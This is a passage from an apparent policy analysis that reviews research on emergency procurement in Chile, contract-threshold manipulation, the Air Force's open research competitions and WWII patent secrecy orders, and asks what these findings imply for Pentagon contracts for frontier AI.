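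### Emergency buying in Chile

In 2020 Chile let public bodies buy directly from a supplier with minimal justification, and created a quick procedure for purchases below about $1,750. Castro, Yarygina and Villalba (2026), in *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization, Efficiency, and Rent-Seeking*, studied contract records from 2019 to 2021. Purchases took about ten fewer days. Unit prices stayed stable on small contracts but rose on larger direct deals. The researchers estimate that the quick procedure saved $64m and the larger deals cost an extra $163m, for a net loss of $99m. This figure covers only the budget and leaves out the value of faster purchases, for example to a hospital short of supplies.

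Pandemic shortages would have raised many prices under any rules, so the effect of discretion is hard to isolate. Two of the results suggest that discretion mattered. Price increases on large direct deals were bigger at agencies with no health role, and prices were more likely to rise when officials cited the emergency to buy something unrelated to the pandemic. The study also cites an experiment in Pakistan in which giving purchasing officers more autonomy cut prices by 9% without reducing quality, so discretion does not always raise prices.

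Chilean officials also split purchases to stay under the $1,750 limit. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation of this kind just below the thresholds for Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. Carril and colleagues found a milder version at the Pentagon's $25,000 threshold. Some of these officials may only have wanted to avoid paperwork. Even so, any rule that applies above a fixed value, such as the $100m threshold in the Banks–Gillibrand bill, is likely to lead officials to keep some contracts just below that value.

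Emergency rules can also affect purchases they were never meant to cover. Romania relaxed its rules only for healthcare supplies, but the risk of corruption rose sharply across all its public procurement, according to research summarised in LSE's *Procurement in a crisis* (2022). Open Contracting Partnership's *Insights into emergency procurement* reports that researchers on 12 projects, covering more than 1.35 million contracts, found higher prices in emergency purchases than in earlier ones. Their comparison does not separate the effect of looser rules from the effect of shortages.

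### Open calls for military research

The Air Force gives small companies research money through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Traditionally it asked for something specific, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology that the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

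Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined the cut-off score. Firms just above and just below it were therefore very similar, and which of them won was close to random. The table shows, in percentage points, how winning changed a firm's chances of later success.

| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 | No positive effect |
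| Venture capital investment | +12 | No positive effect |
| Patent | +8.9 | No positive effect |
| More awards from the programme | No effect | More likely |

These effects are large, since only about 7% of the sample received any venture capital. Open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for conventional awards. Conventional awards mostly helped firms win more awards of the same kind, a form of lock-in the Pentagon wanted to avoid. Open competitions attracted younger firms, but that does not fully explain the results, because open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions.

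A later defence contract shows that the military bought something else from the firm, but it doesn't show whether the earlier product worked. The researchers were also close to the programme, because Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the study.

The Pentagon's 2025 call for frontier AI was broad, like the open competitions. But Howell and colleagues think the open competitions worked partly because firms offered technology the military did not know about or had not realised it could use. That reason hardly applies to ChatGPT or Gemini, so the evidence supports inviting pitches from unknown start-ups more than it supports the awards to the four large AI companies.

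### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

During World War II the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25. An inventor under such an order could not disclose the invention or receive the patent. Because the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to compare long secrecy with short, measuring each group against ordinary patents in the same field and year.

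Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later inventors than those filed in 1940. The gap came from citations in patents filed three or four years after the originals and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work rather than permanently preventing it. Gross found no such loss among firms with government research contracts, possibly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

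Firms with more of their patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the same field, at least until 1960. Most of the effect came from small firms and those without government research contracts. Some may have kept inventing without patents, but Gross thinks they did less research, because relying on trade secrets would have been easier for large firms than for small ones. Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from DuPont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but not from its 1949 catalogue.

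The orders did hide the technology, as new technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books only from 1945. Comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would be misleading, because the patent office chose which inventions to hide and they were more important than average. Gross largely avoids this problem by comparing patents kept secret for long and short periods. His approach assumes that the office did not change its standards during the war, and he found little sign that it did.

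These drawbacks would be much greater for a classified state AI project than for the Pentagon's current agreements. A company that runs its model on a secret network can still sell the same model to everyone else and publish research about it, while scientists in a classified project would need permission to do either.

### How far the results apply to secret AI contracts

None of the studies reported here measures classified contracts directly. The Italian data exclude secret military contracts, the Air Force programme has no classified projects, and Gross measured patents and left out those from the Manhattan Project. None covers other transaction agreements or purchases of frontier AI either. Other transaction agreements would be hard to study because the Pentagon keeps poor records of what follows its prototype agreements.

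Computer equipment and software was among the most common categories in the Pentagon sample, though at under $40,000 these purchases were probably mostly standard products. Ordinary chatbot subscriptions are similar, so advertising them widely should lower the price without much risk. Adapting a model to secret military work is closer to the complex services, where advertising backfired because it attracted weak firms that officials would not have invited. The Pentagon could invite every frontier model company with little of that risk, because there are few of them and it already knows them. The Italian results suggest that inviting enough firms matters more than holding a fully open competition.

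Price, delay and overruns also don't measure the quality of a model's answers. To study these contracts properly, researchers would need the Pentagon's records of what it paid and how often each model made mistakes.
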